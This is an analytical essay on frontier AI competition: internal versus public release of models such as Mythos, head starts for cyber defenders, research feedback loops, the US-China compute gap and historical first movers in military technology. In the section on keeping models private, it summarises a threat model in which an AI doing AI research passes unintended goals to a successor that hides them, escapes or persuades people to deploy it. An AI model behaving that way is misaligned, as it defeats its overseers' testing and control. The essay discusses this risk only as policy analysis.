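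He also argued that SSI was less outmatched than it looked, because its rivals spend so much on inference and on building products. That was a fair point in 2025 but is much weaker now. SSI had raised $7 billion in total by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 alone. Unless SSI has found methods that need far less compute, going without customers has left it with less research capacity than it would otherwise have had.

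SSI may have abandoned its no-product plan. In early August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI intended to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心. SSI had published no research by then, so outsiders could not judge whether its two years of work had succeeded.

OpenAI has long argued for gradual release. In a 2023 statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence, it said that releasing increasingly powerful models would give people and governments time to adapt, and would let the company learn things it could not learn in private. It also said that it might change course if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits. The argument is sensible, but it also suits a company that needs revenue, and it leaves open how long each model should stay in-house first.

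Competition for customers can quickly change a lab's priorities. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The projects he postponed included advertising and agents for shopping and health. These were mostly other products, so the episode is weak evidence that competition crowds out long-horizon research.

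In 2026, labs held back some of their strongest models. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. Selected partners got access through Project Glasswing. The US government caused other delays by restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and placing export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable, so a gap between internal and public models is not always a lab's own choice.

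### How far ahead are internal models?

Mythos is the clearest example with known dates of a lab using a model internally well before releasing it. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it publicly four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project. At the recent pace of progress, a four-month lag amounts to almost 5 points on Epoch AI's index.

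In computer security, the gap may have been much larger than that average. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model. Some of the increase may have come from people searching harder the second time, but anyone judging Anthropic's abilities by Opus 4.6 would still have badly underestimated them.

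OpenAI's case shows that a lab can have a more powerful model than the one it is releasing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in September 2026 and revealed the following Tuesday that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These events don't show how many months ahead the unreleased model was, or whether it was ready for ordinary users.

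These cases probably overstate the usual gap, since labs and journalists have more reason to publicise a remarkable unreleased model than a mediocre one. Outsiders would need to know when each lab started using each of its models internally, because with only the release dates they could mistake a longer delay before release for slower progress.

### The argument over keeping models private

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a lab which delays release but keeps using the model internally may be guarding against the wrong danger. Suppose a lab uses an AI that can do AI research by itself to build a more capable successor. If the first system has goals its developers did not intend, it may pass them on. By the time the lab tests the successor for public release, it may be able to hide the problem, escape, or persuade people to deploy it. The crucial moment therefore comes before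 that testing, when the lab gives the first system control of its research.

The essay recommends that labs not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests releasing them publicly before using them for that research. It warns that laws attaching safety requirements to public release, such as California's SB 53, could lengthen the period when only the lab has the model.

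Long private use has other drawbacks. Governments and voters find out late what AI can do and have less time to respond. Outside safety researchers cannot study the most advanced systems, and a few people at one company have a tool that nobody else has. These problems get worse as research speeds up and the capability gap widens. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer lag can also make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

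But the argument does not show that releasing a model makes the lab's internal use of it safer. If the danger is in letting an AI run research, the lab can still do that the day after release. Outsiders may notice a problem and raise the alarm, but that helps only if they notice in time and the lab listens. Restricting internal use would address the danger most directly.

A lab also has good reason to delay release, because rivals can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). The essay says that speeding up rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Nobody in this debate has measured how much time this access saves a rival. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which might reduce how much release helps rivals if they cannot disguise what they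 are doing.

Misuse is a stronger reason to wait. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, even a few months of delay could matter a great deal. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it may not over several years, because defenders learn from regular releases what to expect, and a long delay could end in a sudden jump that nobody has prepared for. The kind of misuse also matters. Defenders can use a model to find and fix software flaws, so refusing everyone's requests for that help would greatly hinder them. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a model can refuse dangerous requests about them without hindering defenders as much.

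Some benefits of openness do not require a public release. CNAS recommends requiring labs to report certain severe risks to the government, especially risks from internal use. Officials would then learn about a dangerous model without rivals or criminals gaining access to it. The public would learn less than it would from a release, and the approach depends on officials understanding the reports and being willing to act on them.

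### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues model a compromise in which defenders get a new model before everyone else. The lab moves first and commits to the length of that head start in weeks. It can choose zero, which means an immediate public release, or it can withhold the model from everyone. Defenders and attackers then respond as well as they can. Game theorists call this leader-follower structure a Stackelberg game.

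The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the finished patch. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the model. If the weekly chance of success is 31%, a step takes a little over three weeks on average (1/0.31).

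Each week, a defender with Mythos has a 31% chance of finding a flaw, or, at the later stages, a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. Shipping takes one more week, for a total of about 10 weeks. An attacker with Mythos has a 31% weekly chance of finding the flaw and then a 26% weekly chance of writing the exploit, which takes about 7 weeks in total. If both have Mythos, the attacker is therefore ready three weeks before the patch ships, on average. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs almost 12 weeks, and by then the patch is usually out.

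Landolt and colleagues conclude that better models do not help defenders much if attackers get them too. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks become more frequent and total damage hardly changes. They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. But their estimates suggest another cause, since the defender had just as many steps with GPT-4o and needed about 35 weeks, while the attacker needed about 39. Since then, models' chance of writing an exploit has risen more than sixfold, while their chance of writing a patch has a little more than tripled. If future models improve faster at patching, giving both sides the same model could look much better.

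For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the lab's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The general case for a head start is fairly robust. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated capabilities, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases for every new model they examined.

The 24-week figure is much less reliable. The weekly chances come from five security experts simulated by GPT-5.1, who read test results and estimated the rest. Nobody knows how much the lab loses by delaying, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one at which the lab faces a real choice. They set the loss from each week of delay at 5% of the weekly damage from an attack on completely unpatched systems. The answer also falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix instead of two.

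The model also has no rival labs. If a competitor publicly releases an equally capable AI model in week 8 of a 24-week head start, attackers can use that one, and the remaining 16 weeks protect hardly anyone. The lab would meanwhile still be losing sales, so it would probably end the head start early. The lab in the model also counts damage to other people as its own loss. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real lab might choose a shorter head start than would be best for society.

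Even if defenders get a head start, the main objection to private use remains, because the lab can keep using the model for research throughout the 24 weeks while the public still learns about it late. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that access for selected partners provides only some of the benefits of full release, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The case for waiting is strongest when a model is much better at attacking than its predecessor and defenders have specific work to do before everyone gets it.

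### Should labs share internal models with rivals?

A more radical proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a lab to let researchers at rival labs use any model that its own staff use. Labs value such access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI staff used Anthropic's coding tool in the period before GPT-5's release. Under the proposal, an excellent research model would speed up every lab's work, so building one would no longer put a lab ahead. Each lab would have less reason to hurry to automate AI research and more reason to let a rival pay for it.

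Having to share a model can deter a lab from building it if customers would pay less than it costs to build. Suppose a coding model costs 10 to build, would earn 8 from customers, and gives its owner a research advantage worth 6 as long as nobody else has it. A lab that can keep the model to itself gains 4 by building it. If the lab has to share, it loses the advantage and would lose 2 overall, so it doesn't build the model. But if customers would pay 12, the lab builds it either way. Given how much Anthropic's customers were paying in 2026, the second case seems more realistic for coding models. If so, having to share them would do little to slow the leading labs.

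It could even speed up the field at first, since labs that had fallen behind would get better tools. Its supporters accept this and hope that weaker incentives will slow progress later, but the acceleration is more certain than the slowdown. More labs near the frontier would also make it harder to agree on a pause.

Sharing models with rivals also raises serious practical problems. A lab could charge rivals an absurdly high price or give them a weakened version. It would also have to find enough compute to serve them, and research agents use a lot. If 1,000 outside researchers each used as much compute as OpenAI's median researcher, they would use about $600 million worth a year. Rivals might use less if they had to pay full price, but then the lab would keep some of its advantage. Sharing an untested model with several other companies would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse.

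The best part of the proposal is outside testing. Safety teams at other labs would see a model while it was still in internal use and might find faults that its developer had missed. But a lab could get that benefit without giving rivals a research tool, by giving independent evaluators the same access as its staff and limiting what they use it for. This would be cheaper and would help competitors much less. It wouldn't remove the incentive to race, but sharing with rivals might not either.

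## Does an early lead in AI grow or fade?

Whether a lab should give up sales for research depends partly on how long the resulting lead lasts. If rivals can copy its results within a few months, the lead may not earn back the lost sales. But if a better model helps the lab build the next one sooner, the lead may grow without the lab giving up more sales, and the case for research becomes much stronger.

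### The research feedback loop

When AI agents do the research, better AI means more researchers or better ones. Suppose a lab with a fixed number of chips finds a way to get the same performance from half the computation. It can then run twice as many agents, and they should find the next improvement sooner, provided it isn't much harder to find than the last. It is usually somewhat harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Progress accelerates only if each improvement increases research output by more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next one.

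Economists express this condition with a number, r, which measures the returns to research. Each time a lab doubles its total research to date, its efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. As Epoch AI explains in its essay on software progress, the threshold is 1, above which progress can accelerate even if the lab buys no more chips.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the lab has twice as many agents to do it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, this ratio is 0.71, and the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months. If r is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and they take 12 and 24 months.

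Suppose a rival with the same number of chips follows the same path six months later, without copying anything. The lead stays at six months, but the capability gap, measured here as the ratio of the leader's AI efficiency to the rival's, depends on r.

| Returns to research, r | Months per doubling | Gap at month 6 | Gap at month 12 | Gap at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
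| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 11.7 |

The leader's advantage grows if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, even though its lead in time does not shrink. The trend in the bottom row cannot continue for long, because the same arithmetic gives infinite efficiency before month 21. A real lab would first run short of chips or have to wait for its experiments to finish.

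Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's essay identifies two large errors in them, which point in opposite directions. The estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, while the essay's best guess is that it grows tenfold, and correcting this would raise r several-fold. But they also count gains that came from bigger training runs as the work of researchers. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab with brilliant automated researchers but no extra chips could not get the gains that depend on bigger runs. On balance, the essay argues against a dramatic acceleration, but it still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year.

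Some evidence for a high r comes from the public contest to train a small language model quickly, which METR used to compare agents with people. Since January 2025, each successful entry has improved the record by about the same percentage, and METR was surprised to find that the human effort behind each entry had not clearly risen. If improvements aren't getting harder to find, the loop should accelerate. But the effort figures come from two interviews and an AI judge, and some contributors had help from AI, which could hide rising difficulty.

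Recent rapid progress does not settle the matter either. Labs have kept adding staff and chips, so efficiency could have doubled at a steady rate even with r well below 1.

### A constant lead and a growing gap

A lead of a given number of months also gives a larger capability advantage when the whole field speeds up. If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A six-month lead is therefore a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 64 if it doubles every month.

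Eth and Davidson estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast, so that efficiency doubles every one or two months instead of every six. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses this range. At the fast end, efficiency would grow by a factor of 64 in six months, which would take three years at the old pace. A rival six months behind would therefore be as far behind in capability as a rival three years behind at the old pace.

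A leader's advantage in AI capability can grow even as its lead in months shrinks. If the lead falls from six months to three while the time capability takes to double falls from six months to one, the leader goes from being twice as capable as its rival to eight times as capable.

How much more useful a 64-fold advantage in efficiency makes a model depends on the task. The rival's model may already be good enough to summarise a contract, but the advantage could be decisive in discovering a new training method or breaking into a well-defended network. No formula converts efficiency into success at these harder tasks.

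### How followers catch up

The analysis so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a paper by two law professors, describes how quickly AI knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Knowledge also flowed back, as Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

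Distillation is a more direct way to catch up, because the follower trains its model on the leader's outputs. In an early example, the distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

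Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic blamed distillation for Chinese rivals' rapid gains and wanted tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in attributing their success to copying. Distillation certainly helps, but if software improves several-fold each year, a capable lab should be able to match a months-old model with less compute than the original needed, even without it. Distillation is much more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because a lab that only imitates another's model has nothing left to imitate once it draws level.

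A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Suppose a lab builds three generations of models, each of which does much of the research for the next, and then sells access to the third. A fast follower, a developer that lets others go first and catches up at lower cost, can pay to use the third generation to build the fourth without having paid to develop the first two. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model in-house or limiting outside use, but it then loses sales.

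Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, but not always to the follower. According to Dan Wang's essay *America and China* in Freedom Frequency, higher salaries and much more compute draw many Chinese researchers to US labs.

Theft could close a gap faster than any of these, because a stolen model doesn't need to be retrained. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US lead is effectively an illusion if China can steal models or research secrets, and that US labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. This seems right about the lead in models, but China would still need chips to run the models it stole.

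Leaders in some technologies have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, huge investment and practical skills that are hard to write down. An AI leader's ideas are therefore likely to leak long before it loses its advantage in chips.

### Does racing ahead speed up competitors?

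Arbel and Tokson draw a stronger conclusion from these leaks. They argue that racing ahead often helps competitors advance, and that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it.

Racing by a US lab can help a Chinese lab reach a capability sooner, as Arbel and Tokson argue, without shrinking the US lead. Suppose the US lab would reach the capability in 12 months at an ordinary pace, or in 8 if it races, and the Chinese lab can copy it four months later. Racing brings the Chinese lab's date forward from month 16 to month 12, but the lead is four months either way. The lead shrinks only if racing also makes copying easier, for example because the US lab neglects security, which Arbel and Tokson do worry about.

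That defence of the lead is a weak argument for racing, though. In the example, racing doesn't extend the US lab's lead, and both labs reach the capability four months earlier, with less time to make it safe. To justify racing, supporters need to show that the lead is worth more at the end than at the beginning. A four-month lead means 1.6 times the capability if capability doubles every six months, and 16 times if it doubles every month. So the best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that a leader which automates research first, keeps its models in-house and has more chips could turn a short lead into a very large gap before its ideas leak.

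Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI may be an exception, but doubt that it would produce a durable lead. They note that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and expect hardware and electricity to become the real limits. China builds power stations quickly, so it could do well if electricity is the limit. But diminishing returns alone don't stop progress from accelerating. With r at 2, progress accelerates even though each doubling takes 41% more research than the last. Returns have to diminish fast enough to bring r below 1, and nobody knows whether they do.

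### RAND's test for a self-reinforcing lead

To distinguish temporary leads from lasting ones, Sytsma's report for RAND defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance. Whether a lead grows or fades depends on how the leader's advantages reinforce each other once its head start is over, and the size of the initial lead does not determine the outcome.

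The model has two economic blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they deploy it (z) and how much hardware they have. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality. When the head start has ended and hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

The two λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λ is negative, the follower catches up, and at −0.14 a year the gap halves in about five years. β measures how much deployment improves the technology, for instance through data from users, and ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment. A lead fades if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ.

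Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is only 0.01, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, and the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own. In the long run, the logarithmic gap then doubles about every seven years, turning a twofold advantage into a fourfold one.

Sytsma calls this second case a flywheel. Deployment improves the technology, and better technology increases deployment. A lead can also grow through reinvestment when chips limit deployment. The leader earns more, buys more chips, deploys more AI and learns from it. The third route is the research loop, where λₓ itself is positive because better AI directly speeds up AI research. Two of the three routes depend on deployment, so a developer that gives up all its customers to concentrate on research may lose a source of its lead.

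Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. About 21% of them ended in convergence. Another 28% diverged, but so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

The share of simulations with a hundredfold gap rose from 42% with a three-month head start to 60% with a two-year one, but the share that converged hardly changed. So in this model, a longer head start mostly enlarges leads that would have grown anyway, and does little to preserve leads that would otherwise fade.

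The research loop was present in 96% of the cases with a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment accounted for 80 of the other 82, and the deployment flywheel for two. Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. A package of measures to restrict the leader's chips and slow its growth prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without a research loop, but in only 6% of the cases with one. Trying to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective in both sets of cases. A follower that expects a research loop therefore has reason to act early, which may make the competition more dangerous.

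These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations had a positive value, which guarantees divergence. By this arithmetic, almost 80% of the simulations with a research loop reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the loop exists, which the model cannot establish.

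Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that nobody loses control of it and that the strength of each feedback stays constant for 20 years. Catching up may get easier as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could then level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

The evidence on reinvestment is mixed. Arbel and Tokson argue that customers switch easily between AI models, which would make it hard for a leader to keep earning more than its rivals. Anthropic's high markup in 2026 suggests leading labs can earn a great deal while they are ahead. But a lab needs years of such earnings to build a lasting hardware advantage, and Anthropic has not been that profitable for long.

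### How far behind are Chinese labs?

In November 2026, Freedom Frequency put the US lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months. At the recent pace of progress, that is a gap of 7 to 10.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The lead may be growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, put the earlier lead at three to six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These sources may have measured different things, so their figures are weak evidence that the lead is growing.

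The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so open-weight models trail by about as much as Chinese models do. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best US models, but a company's claims about its own product are weak evidence.

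China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a very different impression. In October, the state-run newspaper put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. A gap that small can still reflect a lead of many months. If the best US model scores 95% on a test and the best Chinese model 92%, the Chinese lab might still need half a year to gain those three points, because the remaining questions are the hardest. As models approach the maximum score, percentage gaps shrink even if the lead in months does not.

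The difference in compute is much larger. Freedom Frequency estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack puts the ratio at about nine. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It says the main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

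Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates that the working chips at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, are equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the buildings' cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips the buildings probably held. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

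Horinger is among the largest AI data centres in China, but the 7% figure compares only two sites. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times Horinger, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US government could cut off much of that supply, and Parekh describes moves in November to do so. Chinese labs therefore have access to more compute than Huawei's output suggests, but that access is less secure.

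### What if AI did most of the research?

The lead of six to nine months was measured when people still directed the research and labs sold most of their best models. Automation could change how much a lead is worth and how easily rivals can copy the leader.

Compute would probably matter more, because a lab could use its chips to run AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, the same relationship that Gan assumed. The Chinese lab would then need a year to make the progress that the US lab makes in a little over six months. If the Chinese lab copied nothing, a six-month US lead would grow to almost twelve months over that year.

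Chinese labs have not fallen behind nearly that fast. Copying may have made up the difference, or compute may have mattered less while people did most of the thinking. US labs could pull away by holding back their models if copying has kept Chinese labs close, but this would achieve much less if compute has mattered less than expected.

The 3.5 figure could also change. The United States divides its compute among several competing labs, so if China pooled its chips in one project, the gap between the leading projects would be smaller than the gap between the national totals.

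Theft would also become more valuable, since a stolen model could do AI research for the lab that stole it. But if a Chinese lab caught up by stealing the best US model and then worked at 1/1.9 of the US lab's speed, it would be almost three months behind again after six months. At one doubling a month, that gap would be a factor of about 7. To stay level, the Chinese lab would need to keep stealing models or get more chips.

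Labs can hold back their strongest models, so published scores might not show such a lead growing. Sytsma recommends that governments instead watch the strength of the feedback, including how fast deployment is growing, how much developers are investing in hardware and how much deployment improves their models. For the research loop, the most useful figure would be how much each new model speeds up work on its successor. METR's assessment of Anthropic was an early attempt to measure something close to this.

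## What does a state gain by being first with military AI?

Even a growing lead in AI helps a state in war only if its armed forces can use it. Some people think such a lead could give a state a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of this as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A state might gain it peacefully, by outgrowing every other economy, but most of the debate is about military force. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work) was close and would arrive suddenly.

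### The argument that months could decide

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all better than the best humans, working day and night. In his view, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and armies without their help would soon be hopelessly outclassed.

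Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

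If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two and a half years would be worth 25 years at the normal pace, and a six-month lead would be worth five. Military research would have to run 50 times as fast as normal for a six-month lead to be worth 25 years. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if AI improves so quickly that those months separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He also suggests that the leader might not need to deploy its systems widely, because the first superintelligences might be able to hack a less advanced military and shut it down.

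The Gulf War is a favorable example, though, because the coalition had already bought its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a laboratory that is 25 years ahead has only designs. A state can also destroy an army without getting what it wants. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give its developer military advantages, but the United States had enormous military advantages over the Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021.

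Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles that were still launched. He points out that Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the roughly 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. But at that rate, about three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through, and each could destroy a city.

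The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would make a successful first strike possible (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025). He argues that an attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

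That seems right for now, but a state may lose confidence in its deterrent long before an enemy can destroy it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of missile submarines, which are safe because they are hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. A century of expected progress would then arrive by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up this research that much, but navies plan their submarines assuming it won't.

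### Who can afford to change?

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, offers a different account of who benefits from new weapons. In his adoption-capacity theory, a state needs two things to adopt a military innovation, enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. An expensive weapon that helps a military do its existing job better should favour rich, established powers. An innovation that requires a different kind of military creates an opening for others, because the leading force has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

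His favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it with HMS Furious in 1918, but it led the world in battleships and saw the carrier mainly as a way to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had to fight across the Pacific, used carriers as moving airfields. This transformed naval warfare, and the British navy fell behind.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which had many uses and spread widely. Companies and universities do most of the research, so secrets are hard to keep. *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, a later essay, distinguishes military uses by how closely they resemble commercial ones. A system that searches drone footage resembles commercial image recognition, so rivals should catch up quickly. Software that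 helps a commander manage a complicated battle has few commercial equivalents, so its inventor could keep a much larger advantage.

Horowitz makes an exception for AGI, which he thinks would give the first mover a substantial advantage. He and Aschenbrenner disagree less than they seem to, because Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which is built to do one thing. His conclusions don't automatically apply to today's leading models, which write software and work in many fields.

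His point about organisations applies to general AI as well, at least while people run the armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on militaries depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would plan the reorganisation, or build robot forces that need no retraining, but generals and ministers would still have to accept the plan and pay for it.

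### Dreadnought, the tank and the atomic bomb

Neither theory fits all of the history well. In three famous cases, the first mover fielded a new weapon long before its main rival did.

| Weapon | First mover | Main rival | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 |
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 18 |
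| Atomic bomb | United States, August 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 (first test) | 48 |

HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns, where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every existing battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. Because Britain had far more of these older ships than Germany, it gave up part of its lead and started a new race. It may have had little choice, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships. Germany then built its own and had to widen the Kiel Canal to get them through.

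No naval war broke out during those 34 months, and for the first two years Britain had only one battleship of the new type. By 1914 it had about 50 percent more of them than Germany, but it owed that lead to money and shipyards rather than its early start. This fits Horowitz's theory well. The new battleships were expensive but did the same job as the old ones, so the richest established navy kept its lead.

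Being first to use tanks gave Britain an advantage in the First World War, but not nearly enough of one to decide the war by itself. Britain first used them on the Somme on 15 September 1916, when it had 49 and about a third failed to reach the start line. At Cambrai in November 1917, several hundred tanks broke through the German defences, but Germany recovered most of the ground within about two weeks. Tanks helped the Allies win in 1918, when Germany had built only 20 of its own.

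Germany, the follower, made much better use of the tank in 1940 than Britain and France did. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have tanks, while Britain and France had more than twenty years to build on their early start. When Germany attacked on 10 May, France alone had more tanks than the attacking force, and many had thicker armour. But Germany had concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, put radios in them and trained them to work with aircraft and infantry. They reached the Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Of the three cases, this one best supports Horowitz, because the outcome depended far more on organisation than on who had invented the weapon.

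The atomic bomb is the best case for the strong claim, since no other state had anything like it. American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. Over the next four years, the United States could not use its monopoly to control Soviet behaviour. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949.

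One reason the United States gained little obvious advantage from its nuclear monopoly is that it had few usable bombs. In mid-1947 it had about 13, none of them assembled, and a team of 39 people needed two days to put one together. It was also unwilling to start another war. The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but we don't know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

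The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. The CIA's best guess was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953, but Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. It was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, built with the help of spies. A state that plans to wait until the last moment to use its lead in AI could likewise overestimate how long that lead will last.

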